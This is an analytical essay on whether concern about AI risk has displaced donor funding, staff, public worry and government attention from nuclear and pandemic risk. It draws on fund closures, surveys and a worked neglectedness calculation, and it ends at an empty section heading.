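The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the fund's managers thought their other work was more useful, and that some of the grants they were most excited about were legally complex and created risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses the fund. The managers acknowledged that the fund, despite its broad remit, had become mostly focused on AI risk over the last few years, but they did not cite a low opinion of nuclear or pandemic work as a reason for closing it. About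 $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million will start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

The successor fund will, at least for now, support biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI. EA Funds says this is because its staff see fewer opportunities elsewhere and have limited expertise. The old fund was already unlikely to support a proposal on missile warning systems, and the new one won't support it unless it involves AI.

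When the old fund started in 2017, few others made AI safety grants. Several now do, some on a far larger scale. The fund's managers could have responded by looking at neglected risks, but the fund drifted towards AI as the others arrived. It is unclear how much funding other risks lost, because nobody has shown that the fund ever gave them much. The loss cannot have been large in dollars, since the fund's grants averaged less than $4 million a year across all causes.

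Longview Philanthropy's public *Emerging Challenges Fund* opened in August 2022 and granted more than $3.5 million to reduce risks from advanced AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Longview announced the fund's closure in 2026, although by its own count 2,171 people had given $1.5 million the year before. Its stated reason was that a public fund covering several causes takes sustained attention, while Longview's strength lies in advising major donors.

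The fund had leaned towards AI before it closed. In the grants that Longview Philanthropy listed for 2024, the largest sum was $733,000 for six European civil society groups working on the European Union's AI law. The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington institute, got $210,000 to promote deterrence without nuclear weapons. Longview still has a Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund alongside its fund for frontier AI, and it pointed small donors to another mixed fund run by Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to pledge part of their income. The closure removed a convenient way for ordinary donors to support work on several risks at once, but there is no sign that it moved money from nuclear work to AI.

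### The largest funder and an analysis that changed

Coefficient Giving matters more than any of these funds because of its size. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a forum post summarizing effective altruist funding, seemed to show how its priorities had changed under its old name, Open Philanthropy. The post reported that grantmaking had fallen steadily since FTX collapsed in 2022, and that AI and other long-term causes were now putting pressure on funding for global health. It described its 2025 figures as a rough estimate.

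*Historical EA funding data* then added more data, along with a note at the top warning that the additions affected some of its conclusions and directing readers to a newer dataset. In the comments, its author explained that the figures covered only Open Philanthropy's grants, not those of Tallinn's fund or EA Funds. Grants often reach a public database months after approval, so the latest year tends to show a drop until the records are filled in. Anyone who quoted the first version as proof that AI was drawing money from other causes relied on figures that were later changed.

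Coefficient's figures don't fit the first version either. Its AI commitments and its biosecurity grants both roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025. EA Funds notes that Coefficient also raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommended global health charities from $175 million to $1 billion. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz can change how much they give as well as how they divide it, and lately they have given more to several causes at once.

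Work on nuclear war gains little from this growth. According to Garcia, Open Philanthropy did not list nuclear, climate or general resilience work as priorities and gave them only a very small fraction of its money, so its spending on AI can't have taken much from them. They might have received more if the foundation had never become interested in AI, but grant records can't settle that.

Biosecurity work unrelated to AI may have lost funding even if total biosecurity spending did not fall. In *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, Benjamin Todd gave his impression that at least 60 per cent of the movement's resources for catastrophic risk went to AI safety or to problems that follow from AI, and that even people working on biological risk were "pretty focused" on where AI and biology meet. If a grantmaker who once paid for better masks now pays for tests of whether a chatbot can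 help someone make a virus, the biosecurity budget stays the same but the older kind of pandemic work loses funding. Garcia drew the same distinction when he counted "AI-driven biorisk" among the causes that had gained. There is no comparable breakdown of biosecurity grants from before and after the rise of AI.

### Losses with other causes

The biggest loss of funding for nuclear work began before the AI boom. The MacArthur Foundation had supported the field for decades and estimated that it provided around 45 per cent of the philanthropic money for civil society groups working on nuclear issues. The foundation's *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* puts its nuclear grants from 2015 to 2020 at just over $100 million, or about $17 million a year. At the end of 2020 the foundation decided to stop funding the field. It spent about another $30 million on a final programme and made the last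 payments at the end of 2023.

In *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who ran MacArthur's nuclear programme, explained that they did not see a "line of sight" to its ambitious goals within the time available, and they did not mention AI. The timing also makes AI an unlikely cause, because ChatGPT was still two years away and the whole field of AI safety was spending $50 million a year at most. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* counts the nuclear programme among four large programmes that MacArthur ended within a few years, though grantees said that the nuclear field suffered most because it had so few other funders.

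MacArthur's departure accounts for about $17 million of the $20 million fall in yearly private nuclear funding that Todd estimated, which leaves only about $3 million a year for AI, or anything else, to explain. The two figures are not independent, because Todd himself attributed the fall to MacArthur.

New funders might have replaced the money. Toma (2022) expected the gap after 2023 to be about $5 million a year once newcomers such as Longview were counted. The MacArthur Foundation had given ten of the field's main organisations flexible grants to help them through the transition. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), which draws on interviews with 68 people, reports that nearly half of these organisations found some replacement money, but most still worried about keeping up their work, and a couple thought that their organisation or the field was in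 crisis.

AI could have attracted donors who would otherwise have funded nuclear work, but such donors would be hard to find because people seldom announce the grants they decided not to make. Longview is the one clear case of a large adviser on AI giving that considered nuclear work in these years, and it entered the field.

The effect of FTX's collapse is harder to separate from that of AI, because its founder's donations stopped in the same month that ChatGPT appeared. Todd talked to more than 25 people in the field around the end of February 2024 and concluded that donors had less money than before and that there were many more AI safety projects worth funding. A nuclear or food project applying in 2023 faced both poorer donors and more competition from AI, and its applicants could not tell from a rejection letter which was the reason. FTX's collapse is a weak explanation for ALLFED's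 troubles, though, because those began two years later and with a different donor.

Funders tend to explain their choices by saying that AI has become more urgent. This explanation describes how displacement happens, though it is sometimes offered as an alternative to displacement. If the people who recommend Tallinn's grants cut funding for food resilience because they had come to fear AI more, then AI risk drew the money away, whether or not the cut was right.

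### Money that went the other way

In 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Longview, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens founded the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which Carnegie runs, to put new money into nuclear work. According to Carnegie's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026), nearly 500 projects applied to the consortium's first open call, and 12 received grants of between $190,000 and $680,000, totaling $5.44 million. The funded projects include a study of whether inspectors could verify compliance with the treaty that bans nuclear weapons in space, and dialogues between China and the West.

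Longview helped pay for ten of the twelve while its AI giving was growing fast. Its case resembles that of a donor who adds AI grants without cutting its other grants. Longview advises several wealthy people, so the money for nuclear projects may well come from clients who would never have chosen AI.

The consortium's $5.44 million would replace about a third of MacArthur's former annual grants, even if the recipients spent it all in one year. Part of the money comes from Carnegie Corporation of New York, which was already a major nuclear funder and still makes separate nuclear grants, including $800,000 to Princeton and $600,000 to Harvard. Some of Carnegie's share might have reached similar groups without the consortium.

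Fewer than 3 per cent of applicants succeeded. This shows that many people want to do nuclear work and lack money for it, although it doesn't show how many of the rejected proposals were good. Anyone with an idea could apply to the open call, including groups that already had most of the money they needed. The Global Challenges Foundation, based in Sweden, joined the consortium as a partner and is helping to fund the second round.

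That round, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026), opened in April 2026. It offers grants of $50,000 to $200,000 for small projects and up to $1 million for large ones, with decisions likely in late autumn or winter. The call includes AI only alongside space, cyber and other areas that could make a nuclear crisis harder to control. Applicants can therefore win funding for work on verification or crisis communication without presenting it as AI work. They can no longer do this at the Transformative AI Fund.

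### Organisations and careers

Staff can leave a field even when its grants do not fall. The compiler of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 figures looked only at what each group had done in the last two years, because many earlier grantees had recently turned mainly or entirely to AI, making their names and founding purposes a poor guide to their current work.

A forum commenter with ties to ALLFED said that ALLFED and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, had to shrink, and that five other groups had to turn almost completely to AI: the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), which worked on catastrophic risk in the Spanish-speaking world; Good Ancestors, an Australian policy group; Global Shield, which lobbies governments on catastrophic risk; the EA Hotel, which houses people working on effective altruism projects; and the Institute for Law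 & AI. The commenter admitted to being biased and didn't know exactly how much money had left the other risks.

The evidence is stronger for some of the five organizations than for others. The Institute for Law & AI used to be called the Legal Priorities Project, and the new name makes its change of direction clear. ORCG handed its Latin American contacts over to ALLFED in 2025, which fits the claim that it was leaving its former work but does not show where its staff went. The commenter gave no budgets, job titles or dates for Good Ancestors, Global Shield or the EA Hotel. A policy group may also talk more about AI because ministers are asking about it, while keeping its other projects.

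Even when a change of direction is well documented, the staff may have made it because they became convinced that AI was the greater danger, or because they followed the grants to keep their jobs. The commenter's phrase "had to pivot" suggests the second. The other risks lose people in either case, but a new nuclear fund would bring back only those who had left for lack of money.

The best-known change was at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, which announced in March 2025 that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of human-level AI go well. Its older guides to nuclear war and pandemics remain available, but most of its new effort goes to AI. It does not pay nuclear or pandemic researchers, so the decision did not cut their salaries. The effect will come later, as graduates who might have read about arms control hear mostly about AI instead.

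A year earlier, Todd had attributed the large increase in AI safety workers partly to newcomers attracted by the field's sudden prominence and partly to existing organisations reassigning their efforts. He gave the example of Rethink Priorities, a research group that works on several causes and had started a think tank on AI policy. He did not say how many workers came from each source. Work on nuclear and pandemic risks loses expertise when people like experienced biosecurity analysts move to AI, but not when new computer science graduates do.

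Nuclear organisations also lost people for reasons unrelated to AI. A few grantees told MacArthur's evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. Counting departures alone would wrongly attribute some of these losses to AI. Separating the causes would require asking people who left where they went and what would have kept them.

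A few people can matter a lot in these fields. Garcia, Denkenberger and colleagues cite a review of published research on catastrophic risk, to which ALLFED contributed, that found four of the ten most prolific authors were associated with the charity. Counting papers favours a group that publishes a lot, and it doesn't measure the influence of the work. But when a charity that produces so much of a field's research loses half its team, the field loses more than a comparison of budgets would suggest.

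### Which cases pass the test

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's cut to ALLFED is good evidence that money moved from another risk to AI. The fund had paid for food resilience for years, then reduced its support while moving towards AI. It did not restore the money when its total giving recovered, and no other explanation fits as well. The evidence from the Long-Term Future Fund is weaker. Its managers acknowledged the drift to AI, but the amount that other risks lost is unknown. The Institute for Law & AI and 80,000 Hours moved effort to AI, but neither case shows that nuclear or pandemic groups lost particular staff.

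Neither MacArthur's exit nor the closing of Longview's public fund was a shift to AI. Coefficient's biosecurity budget has grown along with its AI budget, though its older pandemic work may have lost ground. The only loss to AI with a figure is ALLFED's, about $800,000, which the charity said it needed in 2025 to avoid halving its budget. MacArthur's exit, which had nothing to do with AI, removed about twenty times as much every year.

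## Whether AI risk crowds other dangers out of public attention and government budgets

Work on nuclear and biological danger depends mostly on governments, so a slight loss of political interest could cost it far more than ALLFED lost. Fear of AI could cause such a loss if voters who worry about AI stop pressing politicians about these dangers, or if officials move money and working hours to AI whatever voters think. Psychologists have studied the first possibility for years, though they have mostly tested whether other worries crowd out concern about climate change.

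### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that when concern about one danger rises, concern about others falls. The main rival hypothesis, affect generalisation, predicts that a person frightened by one threat will grow more anxious about related ones too. Attention may also be limited even if worry is not, so that someone who reads only about a war is still as afraid of floods as before.

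Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, cite early research from Britain and the United States in which concern about climate change seemed to fall during recessions. They also cite a study of Japan after the 2011 earthquake and nuclear disaster, where people who grew more worried about some threats grew less worried about others.

Sotis (2023), in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, analysed surveys from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019 with equations that ecologists use for competing species and for predators and prey. Growing worry about the economy often reduced worry about the environment, but growing worry about the environment often increased worry about the economy. If the same holds for other remote dangers, worry about the economy is more likely to reduce fear of AI than fear of AI is to reduce fear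 of nuclear war.

Covid-19 allowed researchers to test whether a new danger reduces concern about an existing one. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was did not change significantly. The fourth, the danger to respondents and their families, fell by an average of 0.10 on a five-point scale. The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference divided by the spread of the answers) was 0.09, below the 0.10 threshold that Evensen and colleagues set for even a small effect. After three months of lockdown, 55 per cent still thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than Covid, while 33 per cent thought the opposite.

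People talked about climate change much less early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145 per cent of the British tweets that Evensen and colleagues collected for the year before the pandemic, and in 0.064 per cent of those from March to August 2020. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) covers every link that Facebook users in the United States shared. The typical daily share of links about climate change fell from 0.25 per cent to 0.05 per cent when the pandemic took hold in spring 2020, then recovered briefly during that autumn's wildfires.

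Weber herself helped to test whether worry fell along with attention. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the study, drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As Covid cases rose, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but worry about both increased. The published version, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), covers the United States, Italy and China. It finds limited evidence for a finite pool of worry, though there may be a finite pool of attention.

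Other evidence, though, suggests that one danger can draw attention away from another. Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, political scientists at Stony Brook University, found in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (2022) that when Covid cases and deaths rose, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger. Stony Brook Medicine announced the result, based on nearly 19 million tweets, under the headline *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). The headline overstates the finding, because people who tweet are not a representative sample of the public and a calmer tweet may come from someone who is just as worried. A follow-up with nearly 24 million posts, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), found the same pattern, strongest in 2020 and weaker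 in each of the next two years.

Experiments on policy support are less reassuring. In one described by Błaszczyk and Dyczek, Europeans who read about Covid or Russian aggression alongside climate change supported climate policies less than those who read about climate change alone. Policy support matters more to budgets than worry does, but the two are connected. According to *Credible Threat*, people who saw the coronavirus or climate change as a greater threat were more willing to have the government pay for research to reduce it, whatever their politics.

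### Do stories about AI extinction distract from AI's present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument that critics had made against the 2023 extinction statement. The two University of Zurich political scientists registered their hypotheses beforehand and ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

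Hoes and Gilardi had three groups of participants each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in writing quality. Participants then rated outcomes on up to three scales: how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

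The extinction headlines made people take extinction more seriously. They raised the rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings of those harms should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
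|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested 69 hypotheses, a few of which would look significant by luck. The only negative change is the 0.42 drop in perceived impact in May. Its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce the drop. Half the May participants were British and all the June participants were American, so the headlines may have had a real effect only in Britain, but chance is the simpler explanation.

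The result is good evidence about worry but weak evidence about attention. Participants read extra stories about extinction without losing any about other subjects, whereas a newspaper that puts AI extinction on its front page has to leave another story off it. In the Covid studies, it was attention that ran short. Reading five headlines and then immediately answering a questionnaire also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage, and AI may take up ministers' time even if voters' fears do not change. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

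An AI governance researcher who leans towards the side worried about extinction looked for the same crowding-out effect in public data from 2023. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were more common after that spring's burst of extinction coverage than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the coverage. Critics who campaign on AI's present harms gained Twitter followers faster than before. In a statistical model of the search data, the estimated effects of interest in extinction on other searches were mostly close to zero, with a moderate decrease for "copyright" and a moderate increase for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software. But the model assumes that no hidden factor drives both kinds of search, and the researcher conceded that this assumption was unlikely to hold.

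Grants for work on AI's present harms did not fall either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000, and in August 2023 it gave the group a three-year grant of $1.33 million. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they would spend more than $200 million on AI's present harms. Grants take months to arrange, so these figures rule out only a rapid collapse in funding.

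In 2023 the MacArthur Foundation, one of the funders, gave $850,000 over two years to two groups working on AI's present harms, while also making its last nuclear payments. The sum was far smaller than its former nuclear grants, and its decision to end those grants came before the AI boom.

### AI beside nuclear war and pandemics

The experiments and the search data both concern distraction from AI's other harms. No published experiment seems to test whether fear of AI makes people care less about nuclear war or pandemics. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants how important other societal issues were. The main text of their article does not report the answers, but the data are public.

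The nearest thing to a test of whether fear of one catastrophe displaces fear of others comes from YouGov polls taken before and after Russia invaded Ukraine. They asked Britons for the most likely causes of human extinction. Respondents could name more than one, so they did not have to drop one cause to add another. In January 2022, 43 per cent named nuclear war. After the invasion 61 per cent did, but the figures for all other causes barely moved, with climate change going from 42 to 41 per cent.

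Fear of AI has not been widespread enough to displace much concern about other dangers. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults to list, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next century. Climate change came up in 58 per cent of answers, nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction in 42 per cent, pandemics in 37 per cent and AI in 9 per cent. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 Americans, 55 per cent chose nuclear war and 26 per cent a pandemic.

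More people now believe that AI could be fatal, but few of them act on it politically. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken around the start of June 2026, about 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Hospitals and schools may compete with catastrophic risks for attention and money more than those risks compete with each other. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 251 Americans ranked eight issues from most important (1) to least (8). Reducing the risk of extinction, from any cause, got an average rank of 5.32, behind healthcare at 2.63, poverty at 2.84 and education at 3.45. In another survey in the paper, 63 per cent agreed that it should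 be the very highest priority of governments and society, but that question didn't mention any other issues. A politician who wants to spend more on AI safety may find it easier to take the money from pandemic stockpiles than from hospitals, but that would be because few votes depend on either risk, not because public fear had shifted from pandemics to AI.

Pew Research Center's *International Opinion on Global Threats* (2025), which covers 25 countries, found that concern about infectious diseases and climate change had fallen. Concern about infectious diseases most likely fell because the worst of Covid had passed. False information, the economy and terrorism now rank among the leading worries.

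### Budget cuts and the reasons for them

Pandemic preparedness has lost a great deal of government money. The World Health Organization faced a $2.5 billion shortfall after the United States, which had supplied a fifth of its resources, withdrew all its funding, according to an article in Think Global Health, a Council on Foreign Relations magazine. The article also examines President Trump's budget request for the 2026 financial year, which would cut $18 billion from the National Institutes of Health, $3.6 billion from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and $6.2 billion from USAID's global health programmes.

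Much of that money pays for ordinary medicine and public health. The cuts most directly related to pandemic defence are smaller. Compared with the year before, the request would cut $360.6 million from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, $215 million from the Strategic National Stockpile, and $95 million from Project BioShield, which buys medicines for use against biological and other attacks. These cuts total about $671 million, nearly twice what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. The request would also add $30 million for modernising disease surveillance and for a "Biothreat Radar" meant to detect new pathogens within 24 hours. Congress decides the final amounts.

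The same request names AI as a strategic priority for several agencies. Think Global Health mentions this beside the cuts without claiming that one caused the other, and officials gave other reasons for the largest cuts. Trump's January 2025 order to leave the WHO cited its handling of Covid, its failure to reform, the influence of other member states and payments he considered unfair. He had first given notice in 2020 on much the same grounds, more than two years before ChatGPT, but President Biden cancelled the withdrawal. The administration justified the cuts to foreign aid by arguing that aid did not serve American interests, and it accused the National Institutes of Health of wasteful spending and risky research. The charge of risky research is itself about pandemics. In May 2025 Trump paused research that makes pathogens more dangerous, which some of his officials blamed for Covid.

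The stated reasons for the vaccine cuts may not be the only ones, since a president who wants money for AI has a motive to find savings. But the AI money in the request is mainly for developing the technology. The article's example is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, which has the task of advancing AI and biotechnology. If such projects took money from vaccines, the cause was enthusiasm for AI or rivalry with China, not fear of AI. Wanting the vaccine money back would therefore be no reason to cut AI safety spending.

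Think Global Health's main complaint is about authority more than money. National security agencies and technology regulators are writing the rules for AI and biotechnology, while the WHO gives technical input but has no vote. Public health officials could therefore lose influence over biological risk even if their budgets recovered.

### Summits, treaties and officials' time

Nuclear risk reduction depends less on grants than on governments' willingness to negotiate, which faded long before AI risk became a political subject. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) traces the decline to 2001, when the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences. Russia responded by abandoning the START II arms treaty and later suspended its part in a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. By 2020 the United States had left the nuclear deal with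 Iran and the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. Evidence of a Chinese build-up emerged in 2021, and Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons in 2022. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 after the one extension it allowed.

AI bills have not taken United States Senate time away from arms treaties. The Senate has had no new nuclear arms treaty with Russia to consider since it approved New START in 2010. AI did not stop health diplomacy either. Governments negotiated the WHO Pandemic Agreement for more than three years, a period that included the first three international AI summits, and 124 countries approved it in 2025.

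AI risk more plausibly competes with other dangers for the attention of the few people who handle all of them, such as heads of government and their national security advisers. An AI summit mostly occupies technology ministries, which would not otherwise work on nuclear weapons, but a meeting between two presidents can cover only a few subjects.

China and the United States come closest to an example of AI talks displacing nuclear talks. Their officials held the two countries' first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and two months later China suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States. China said it did so because of American arms sales to Taiwan. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Attention to AI had thus led to a small nuclear commitment at a time when ordinary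 arms control was producing none.

Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI dealt mainly with software, but it also started work on rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts had sought for years. Without the alarm over AI, the officials involved might have spent the time on a better pandemic plan, or on work unrelated to pandemics.

Staffing records would be better evidence of a trade-off than dates. A foreign ministry might have moved its arms control specialists into a new AI unit and left their old posts empty, or postponed nuclear talks because the negotiators were preparing for an AI summit. For budgets, the clearest evidence would be a document that cuts a pandemic or nuclear programme and assigns the same money to AI safety, or testimony from officials that the two competed for the same funds. For public opinion, researchers could repeat the Zurich experiment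 with questions about nuclear weapons and pandemics, and make participants choose which stories to read, so that time spent on AI would leave less for other subjects.

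## The neglectedness argument for moving the next dollar

If AI has taken money from other risks, that was a mistake only if the money would have done more good where it was. The main reason to think it would have is that donors now give a great deal to AI safety and very little to nuclear work, so the next dollar should go further in nuclear work. This is the argument from neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem already receives. Whether it holds depends on how fast returns fall as a field grows and on how much weight each danger deserves.

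### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The argument comes from a method that effective altruists use to choose between causes. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* page, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 in a GiveWell project that later became Open Philanthropy. In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a mathematical form, which 80,000 Hours adopted.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good that one more dollar does into three factors. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that doubling its resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases those resources. Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra dollar, because the percentages cancel out. One more dollar is a 33 times larger percentage increase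 for a field with $30 million than for one with $1 billion, so it does more good in the smaller field if the two problems are equally important and tractable.

*Against neglectedness* (2017), an essay by a forum writer who goes by Arepo, argues that the cancelling proves nothing, since any quantity would cancel if it were put on the top of one fraction and the bottom of the next. That is true, but splitting the estimate into factors is still useful if the factors are easier to estimate than the final answer. Looking up a budget, for example, is easier than estimating how much good a grant will do. But donors may give neglectedness too much weight because it is the one factor they can measure.

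Tractability is much harder to estimate. In 80,000 Hours' scoring, it can vary by a factor of 10,000 between problems. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, thinks the factor is more like 100 to 1,000 for problems that people choose to analyse. Even a 100-fold range is wider than the 33-fold gap in the example, so a donor who is wrong about tractability can easily be wrong about where the next dollar should go.

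### Why returns fall

People usually take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar pays for something less promising. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *The law of logarithmic returns* that in a field made up of many unrelated problems, total benefit grows with the logarithm of the money spent. Going from $10 million to $20 million would then achieve as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion.

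His evidence includes American drug approvals, which have accumulated at a steady rate while research spending grew exponentially. In 1978 Nicholas Rescher reported the same pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries. Nobody can count the nuclear wars that a research programme prevented the way they can count drug approvals or discoveries, so the rule applies to catastrophic risk only by analogy.

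In symbols, the benefit from work on a risk is *w* ln(*x*), where *x* is the money already spent on it and *w* is its weight, the size of the risk times its tractability. The next dollar is worth *w* / *x*, the slope of that curve. Doubling a field's money adds a benefit of about 0.69 *w*, however large the field is.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that AI risk has a weight of 10 and nuclear risk a weight of 1. Suppose also that AI safety has $1 billion (a round figure between the private totals for 2025 and 2026) and nuclear work has the $30 million a year that Benjamin Todd estimated. If the value of the next dollar is the weight divided by the funding in millions, the next AI dollar is worth 10 / 1,000, or 0.010. The next nuclear dollar is worth 1 / 30, or 0.033, about 3.3 times as much.

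If $3 billion of government spending on nuclear risk also counts in full, the nuclear dollar is worth 1 / 3,030 and the AI dollar is worth about 30 times as much. The two would be worth the same if nuclear work had the equivalent of $100 million in donor money, because 1 / 100 equals 10 / 1,000. Donors supply $30 million of that, so the $3 billion from governments would have to achieve as much as $70 million from donors. Each government dollar would then be worth about 2.3 cents of donor money.

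Returns might also fall more slowly than the logarithm implies. If the next dollar is worth *w* divided by the square root of *x*, AI leads by a factor of about 1.7 even without counting state money.

| Assumption | Which next dollar is worth more |
|---|---|
| Donors' money only, logarithmic returns | Nuclear, by about 3.3 times |
| $3 billion of state money counted in full | AI, by about 30 times |
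| Each state dollar counted as 2.3 cents | Equal |
| Donors' money only, returns falling more slowly | AI, by about 1.7 times |

In the first row, AI risk would need 33 times the weight of nuclear risk for the next dollar to do as much good there, or 60 times if AI safety had the $1.8 billion expected for 2026. In the last row, it would need less than six times the weight. Two donors can therefore agree about the dangers and the budgets but disagree about where the next dollar should go, because one thinks returns fall faster.

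Even on the first row, donors should move only about $64 million from AI safety to nuclear work. As money moves, the next nuclear dollar loses value and the next AI dollar gains some, until the two are equal. AI safety would then have $936 million and nuclear work $94 million, which triples the nuclear budget and cuts the AI safety budget by about 6 per cent. On the second row, donors should move all of their nuclear money to AI safety.

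Funders sometimes reason like this. Oehlsen (2024) describes how Open Philanthropy tries to equalise the value of the last dollar across causes in its global health and wellbeing grants. That portfolio is separate from its work on catastrophic risks, where there is far less evidence about what a grant achieves.

### Todd's funding gap

Todd (2024) made the best-known appeal for more nuclear security funding in *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap*. He pointed out that the film *Oppenheimer* cost more than three times what donors gave in a year to reduce the chance of nuclear war. He also wrote that after the MacArthur Foundation left the field, people with decades of experience would no longer find jobs, just as the danger of nuclear war seemed to be growing.

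Replacements for MacArthur's funding had fallen through. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had planned to give about $10 million a year, and Longview had hired two nuclear grantmakers when FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy raised its standard for grants and concentrated on AI safety and biosecurity. Longview's nuclear programme had only about $500,000 to give in 2023. Todd thought that $3 million a year or more would let it fund the best of the work MacArthur had stopped funding.

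Todd was unsure, however, whether the next dollar would do more good on nuclear risk than on AI risk, and he wrote that Open Philanthropy was not obviously making a mistake. He recommended filling the gap mainly to donors who doubt the case for AI safety, or who have too little money to matter in a larger field. In the discussion under *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, he leaned towards thinking AI safety and the worst biological risks more pressing. He also suggested that a big foundation might leave a good small gap open because its staff have limited time, and a small grant in an unfamiliar field can take hours that they could spend on a much larger one elsewhere.

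One reader replied that the appeal didn't account for past spending. Preventing nuclear war was a top priority for decades, and that work produced experts, institutions and ideas that still help. Todd agreed that people often overlook this, and thought it was a significant reason to favour AI safety because the field is very new.

The formula supports him, since *x* is supposed to be all the money already spent, and the example used yearly budgets only for convenience. Suppose that donors gave nuclear work $50 million a year for forty years, or $2 billion in all, and that AI safety has also had $2 billion so far. AI then leads by its full weight, a factor of ten. But old spending loses value as specialists retire and treaties expire. If it loses a tenth of its value each year, about $500 million of the nuclear total is left, and AI's lead shrinks to a factor of two and a half, or a little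 more if some of the AI money has lost value too.

A field can also be short of money because earlier donors found that the work did not succeed. Another reader had interviewed nuclear experts, a minority of whom thought MacArthur had good reason to leave because it had seen too little impact. A third reader answered that MacArthur's critical evaluation covered only its last big programme, on the materials used in weapons, and that the American withdrawal from the Iran deal in 2018 had badly hurt that programme. The evaluation did not cover MacArthur's nuclear grants as a whole, so the minority view goes beyond the evidence.

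*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* (2018) generalises the worry. Low funding is a weak sign of a good opportunity if the other funders are well informed and want the same things as you, but a better sign if they care about different things. 80,000 Hours gives the example of future generations, which it thinks society badly undervalues. So a gap left by governments is more promising than one left by Open Philanthropy, which shares most of the values of the donors Todd was addressing. Governments and Open Philanthropy have both left gaps in nuclear work.

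### Grilo's case for AI over nuclear war

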